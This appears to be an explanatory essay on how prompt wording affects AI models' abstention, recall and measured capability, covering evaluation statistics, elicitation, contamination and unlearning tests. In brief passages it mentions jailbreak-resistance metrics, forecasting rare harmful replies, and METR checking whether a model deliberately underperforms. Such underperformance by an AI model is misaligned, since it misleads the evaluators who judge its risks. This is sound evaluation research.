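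### Abstention depends on the prompt

Whether a trained model declines to answer depends on the prompt as much as its answers do. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models true-or-false logic problems, then added "Unknown" as a third option, which was never the correct answer. The models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy dropped from 62% to 23% on one of the two datasets.

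The option's name and position had little effect. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the unrelated word almost as often, in one case describing it as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues argue that the models declined problems they could solve. When the researchers removed the option to decline and asked again, the models got about 66% of those problems right, but guessing alone would give 50%. If the models solved some and guessed the rest, they solved only about a third, so much of their uncertainty may have been real.

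The effect was also small on ordinary multiple-choice questions, including medical and general-knowledge exams, where the models chose "Unknown" at most 3% of the time. For factual recall, instructions may matter more than answer options. Differences in instructions probably explain why GPT-4o declined far fewer SimpleQA questions in the original test than in the paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues.

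Training a model on examples of refusals can make it choose an "I don't know" option whether or not it knows the answer. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, studied models with 135 million to 3.8 billion parameters. After this training, some chose the option on up to 95% of science questions, all of which had an answer. When the option was not offered, they were as accurate as before the training.

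Rath also measured how much abstention changes by chance. The test used questions about social stereotypes that gave no basis for an answer, so declining was always correct. The same model sometimes declined a question in one run and answered it in another, although only the random seed differed. The least stable model gave stereotyped answers to 27% of the questions it had declined in another run, compared with under 1% for the two most stable models. A developer who compared one run before training with one run after it could mistake this noise for an effect of the training.

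In that study, rewording a question also often made models switch between guessing and declining to answer. Those models hadn't had the kind of abstention training described here. The main tests of R-Tuning, GeoDe, TruthRL, KARL and TIAR don't compare paraphrases of the same question, so they can't show whether such training makes a model's decision about whether to answer more stable.

There is even less direct evidence for other languages, since those tests rely mainly on English questions. But in the invented example where the Boardwalk has a probability of 0.64 in English and 0.44 in Hebrew, the threshold for λ = 1 implies that a model should answer in English and say "I don't know" in Hebrew. Hebrew speakers would get fewer wrong answers, but they would also miss a correct answer that the model ranks first.

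### What an honest reply would be

Suppose a model usually names the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played, but names Oasis only 20% of the time when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. It could give at least three honest replies to the second question.

A model that would get a question wrong four times out of five could decline to answer, since a user who sees only one answer can't tell whether it is right. However, "I don't know" is misleading if the model has stored the fact, because the user may give up when asking differently would have worked. "I can't answer this reliably" would be more accurate. None of the training methods above teaches this distinction, because they treat all refusals as the same reply.

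The model could try again before replying. Reasoning first often recovers facts that a model can't recall directly, and repeated sampling can help too. Wei and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B took a majority vote over more samples, even without further training, it gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, and declined more often. But voting makes things worse if the most common answer is the wrong one, "The Stone Roses". For this question, the model could instead list several Manchester bands and try to recall where each first played, since it is much better at recalling the place from the band than the band from the place. The extra attempts take more time and money, and they can also produce more wrong guesses, as they did when GPT-3.5 paraphrased questions for itself.

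A model could instead answer every question and report its confidence. Someone doing a pub quiz would accept an answer with a 20% chance of being right, but a journalist checking a date would not, so a single λ chosen during training can't suit both. Che and colleagues recommend this approach for a different reason. If the model must always answer during training, it can't collapse into refusing. The developer sets the confidence threshold only when the model goes into use, and can change it without retraining.

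Rewarding a model only for reporting its confidence honestly can encourage wrong answers. Let $c$ be the reported confidence and $Y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The score $1 - (Y - c)^2$ rewards honest reports, but a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages 0.79, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence gets a perfect 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward of 2 for each correct answer, which raises the first model's average to 1.39 and leaves the second at 1. With this added reward, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its confidence became better calibrated. However, they read the confidence from the model's activations with a linear probe, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

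Reporting confidence seems the best default, because it leaves the decision to the person who would bear the consequences of an error, and the model can still try again first when there is compute to spare. But the reported number can mean either how likely the model is to answer that wording of the question correctly or how strongly it believes the underlying fact. A model might report 90% confidence when asked for the club where Oasis first played, and 20% when asked for the band. These numbers may be perfectly calibrated, if the model answers the two questions correctly at those rates. They still conflict as statements of belief, because anyone 90% sure that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk should be nearly as sure of the band. A user deciding whether to trust a particular reply needs the first kind of number, even though it will change when they reword the question.

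## What the instability means for capability evaluation

Developers, governments and independent testers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do, often before its release. They have to combine results from many wordings and samples into an overall judgment of the model, and the method they use can determine which of two models ranks higher.

### Two models that swap places

Suppose two invented models each answer 100 questions in four wordings.

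| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right in all four wordings | 50 | 30 |
| Questions right in two of the four | 0 | 50 |
| Questions right in none | 50 | 20 |
| Strict accuracy | 50% | 30% |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 55% |
| Best-case accuracy | 50% | 80% |

A company that can't check a model's answers should choose Model A. An assessor concerned about dangerous information should worry much more about Model B, which could give 80 correct answers to someone who keeps rephrasing the questions. A public ranking should use the average, because it estimates how often an ordinary wording gets a correct answer. The average puts Model B slightly ahead.

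Best-case accuracy, like pass@k, may overstate what a person learns from the model, unless they can test the answers or the model refuses to answer all the other wordings of the question.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar advice on behalf of a group of governments that includes the UK and the US. It recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. (For dangerous knowledge, the worst case for society is the model's best result.)

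OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies a worst-case rule to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. If an attacker has n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in all n. This rule separates models with similar average scores. If attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of them has a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row, while one that resists 99.9% has a 90% chance.

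Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model averaged 0.58 over all trials of a virology knowledge test, compared with 0.221 for human experts. A mean is reasonable here because the experts' figure is also an average, and a best-case score could only have widened the model's lead. The ranking of Anthropic's own models is less certain, because it differed between two versions of the test. Claude Mythos 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new version, which Anthropic had recently updated to support newer models' thinking settings, but Opus 5 had led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

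How willing models are to answer can also change their ranking. On closed-book factual questions, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. It would rank higher on correct answers alone, but its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has stored a fact. Suppose also that each wording brings out the fact 30% of the time if the model has stored it, and never if it hasn't. One failure lowers the chance that the model has stored the fact only to 41%. Ten independent failures lower it to about 3%.

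In practice, though, different wordings tend to fail on the same facts. If a quarter of the facts the model has stored can't be retrieved with any of the assessor's wordings, there is still a 21% chance after ten failures that the model has stored the fact being tested, and a 20% chance after a thousand. More tests of the same kind add almost no information, so the assessor has to try a different kind.

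The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this work elicitation. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting a model to break up a task, choosing the best of several responses, and having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would. AISI also gives models tools such as internet access, which would spoil a test of memory but makes sense when testing what a malicious user could achieve with the model.

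Evaluators can also let the model work for longer. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. If a model's success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a model by how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. AISI uses a stricter success rate of 80%. By that measure, the best models on its cybersecurity tasks reached about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

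Extra compute probably stops improving factual recall much sooner than it stops improving tasks where a model can check its own work. AISI found that it helps most on those tasks, for example when the model can run code, but a model can't check its memory of where Oasis first played that way. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The benefit of repeating "Let me think." also peaked at about 2,000 tokens.

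Some failures on capability tests are refusals. Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores on some of its biology tests, so it took several of the results from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for both the version that OpenAI expected to launch and a copy without guardrails.

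Fine-tuning can provide stronger evidence of what a model knows than prompting can. An assessor can train the model briefly on some questions and then test it on unrelated facts. The training can't have taught it those facts, so a large gain suggests that the model had already stored them, as in Heinzerling and Inui's experiment with a small model. If a model still fails after such training, it probably lacks the facts, although the training may have been ineffective.

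Evaluators also look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. METR, an independent evaluator, checked for this by having an AI review GPT-5's reasoning (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

Searching for better prompts can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions. By luck alone, the best prompt will typically score about 59%. The International Network calls reporting results on the questions used for tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning prompts on 70% to 80% of the rest, and keeping the other 20% to 30% unseen until the final test. METR warns in its evaluation guide that evaluators will also overestimate a model if they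 dismiss real failures as spurious.

Evaluators have not agreed on how many prompts or samples to use. The International Network recommends several trials per question, depending on the budget. Outsiders also often can't tell which conditions produced a score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemistry and biology tests and found that all of them were weak on detailed elicitation conditions. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the knowledge or that the evaluator made too little effort to elicit it.

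### Estimating how many theorems a model knows

Even thousands of samples can miss some of what a model could say. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, tried to estimate how much is missed. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases. They counted how many theorems each model had named once, twice, three times and so on.

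Ecologists use the same kind of count to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The method assumes that each item turns up at random and independently, at its own constant rate. If a theorem appears λ times on average in the first round of sampling, the chance that it is absent from that round but appears in a further round $t$ times as long is

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1-e^{-t\lambda}\right) = t\,(\lambda e^{-\lambda}) - t^2\left(\frac{\lambda^2}{2}e^{-\lambda}\right) + t^3\left(\frac{\lambda^3}{6}e^{-\lambda}\right) - \dots$$

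The expressions in brackets on the right are the chances of seeing the theorem exactly once, twice and three times in the first round. If $n_s$ is the number of theorems seen exactly $s$ times, the expected number of new ones is therefore $t n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - \dots$

Suppose a model lists Manchester bands, naming 20 of them once, 8 twice, 3 three times and 1 four times. If we ask for as many names again, so that $t = 1$, we should expect about 20 − 8 + 3 − 1 = 14 new bands.

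Li and colleagues set $t$ to 100, where this formula is useless, because one more theorem seen three times would raise the estimate by a million. They use a smoothed version, called the smoothed Good–Turing estimator:

$$\hat N_{\text{unseen}}(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} h_s n_s, \qquad h_s = -(-t)^s\, P\!\left(\text{Bin}\!\left(k,\tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge s\right).$$

Here Bin is the number of successes in $k$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/(t+1)$. With $k = 8$, the first three weights shrink from 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000 to about 8, −26 and 52.

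| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5, but the estimated total it knows is higher because more of the theorems it named were rare. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express 20% to 50% of what they know, though seven of the nine models in this test named more than half of their estimated total.

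The estimates were accurate when Li and colleagues predicted held-out samples up to three times as large as the observed ones, which is far short of 100 times. They chose 100 partly because the estimates level off at about 80, but the formula levels off regardless of what the model knows, because its weights approach fixed values as $t$ grows. For $k = 8$, these values are 8, −28, 56 and so on. The draws also aren't independent, because a model that has just listed Pythagoras's theorem is unlikely to list it again in the same reply.

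A bigger problem is that the method measures the variety of a model's replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept listing the same theorems, although it almost certainly knew more mathematics than Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. Clearer instructions and longer lists raised the estimated totals. The method therefore estimates how much a model would eventually name in response to one prompt, which may be far less than it has stored.

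### Forecasting rare replies

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) keep the target behaviour fixed and vary the prompt to find out whether a model will ever give a harmful reply in wide use when a small test hasn't produced one. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the behaviour. The highest probability tends to rise with the number of queries, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective one.

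Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line, which extreme value theory predicts for many distributions. It follows that

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-c},$$

where $C$ and $c$ are positive numbers that they estimate from the ten highest scores in the test. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q$ by two thirds:

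| Number of queries | −ln Q | Elicitation probability of the best query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

In the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances and measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give a specific harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fits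 a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. People who learn from each failed attempt would break that assumption. Each forecast is also based on only ten points, so it depends heavily on which queries were in the test.

An assessor could use the same method on a factual question, testing 1,000 wordings and, if none produces the right answer, estimating whether any of 100,000 would. But a model assigns the right answer some small probability even if it never learned the fact, so the forecast would estimate what a persistent user could get from the model, which may include lucky guesses.

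### When familiar wording inflates a score

A model can also score too high because its training data included the test questions, a problem called contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination by rewording 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark whose questions and answers are public. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version, which described the key people or things instead of naming them. Six models answered the original and both rewritten versions at temperature zero. The table gives the accuracy of four of them, in percent.

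| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| Average of all six | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Contamination could produce this drop, because a memorised answer to a published question stops helping when the wording changes. Recall failure could also produce it, because a model that has learned the fact may be able to recall it only from a familiar wording. The indirect version can also be harder because it adds a step. If a question replaces "Oasis" with "the band formed around Liam and Noel Gallagher", the model has to identify the band before it can recall the club.

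The direction of the changes can help distinguish contamination from ordinary recall failures. Recall failures should produce gains as well as losses, because the original wording won't always be the easiest. When Faghih and colleagues reworded SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's gains and losses almost cancelled out. The drops of 13 or 14 points for Llama and Qwen are therefore some evidence of contamination, unless the paraphrases were harder or faulty. A better test would add unpublished questions about equally well-known facts and reword those too. If accuracy fell by the same amount on these questions, contamination would not explain the drop, because the models can't have seen either version.

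Reddy M and Karmakar favour contamination as the explanation for lower accuracy on reworded questions because the largest drops, about 20 points each, were in law and ethics, which they link to high contamination in a separate web search. This link is weak because each subject had only about 17 questions, and the high contamination rates they cite for ethics come from philosophy and moral disputes, while the reworded questions came from a different subject, moral scenarios. By broad category, science and mathematics had the most contamination, but accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5 points. The results by subject also imply an average drop of 11.5 points, which doesn't match the 7 points in the results by model.

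The results for two models are also suspect. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and was the only model to improve substantially on them. DeepSeek-R1's 29% accuracy is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, which suggests that its answers were misread or cut off.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Developers sometimes use training methods called unlearning to remove knowledge, such as personal information, from a model. To show that unlearning worked, an evaluator needs evidence that no reasonable way of asking recovers the information, so even one prompt that recovers it is evidence that unlearning failed.

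Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, tested unlearning with facts about invented authors. After unlearning the facts in English, Llama 3 passed a standard test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script. Unlearning in Hindi didn't carry over reliably to the other languages. The test compares the model with one that never learned the facts, and the model passes if there is no statistically clear difference between them (p above 0.1). Failing therefore shows that a trace of the facts remains, but not necessarily that the model can state them.

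Rewording in the same language may matter less. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), another multilingual study, rewording questions about the forgotten facts changed results by at most 3.7 percentage points and rarely recovered those facts. Results for facts the model was supposed to keep changed more, by up to 20.7 points.

But averages like these can hide occasional leaks. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) took the worst case over several paraphrases and contexts, and found that an earlier benchmark had significantly overestimated how well unlearning worked. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) likewise scores each fact by the paraphrase that recovers the most, whereas earlier work used the mean. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that most evaluations use greedy decoding, which misses answers that appear only after repeated sampling. A model that reveals a forgotten fact in 2% of replies will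 score well on average, but it has an 87% chance of revealing the fact at least once in 100 independent replies.

Rewording a question can also make a model fail on facts it has retained. So if a model fails a reworded question about a fact it was trained to forget, the wording may be responsible instead of the unlearning. Evaluators can check by asking about retained facts in the same style. If the model fails those questions about as often, its failures are weak evidence that it has forgotten anything.
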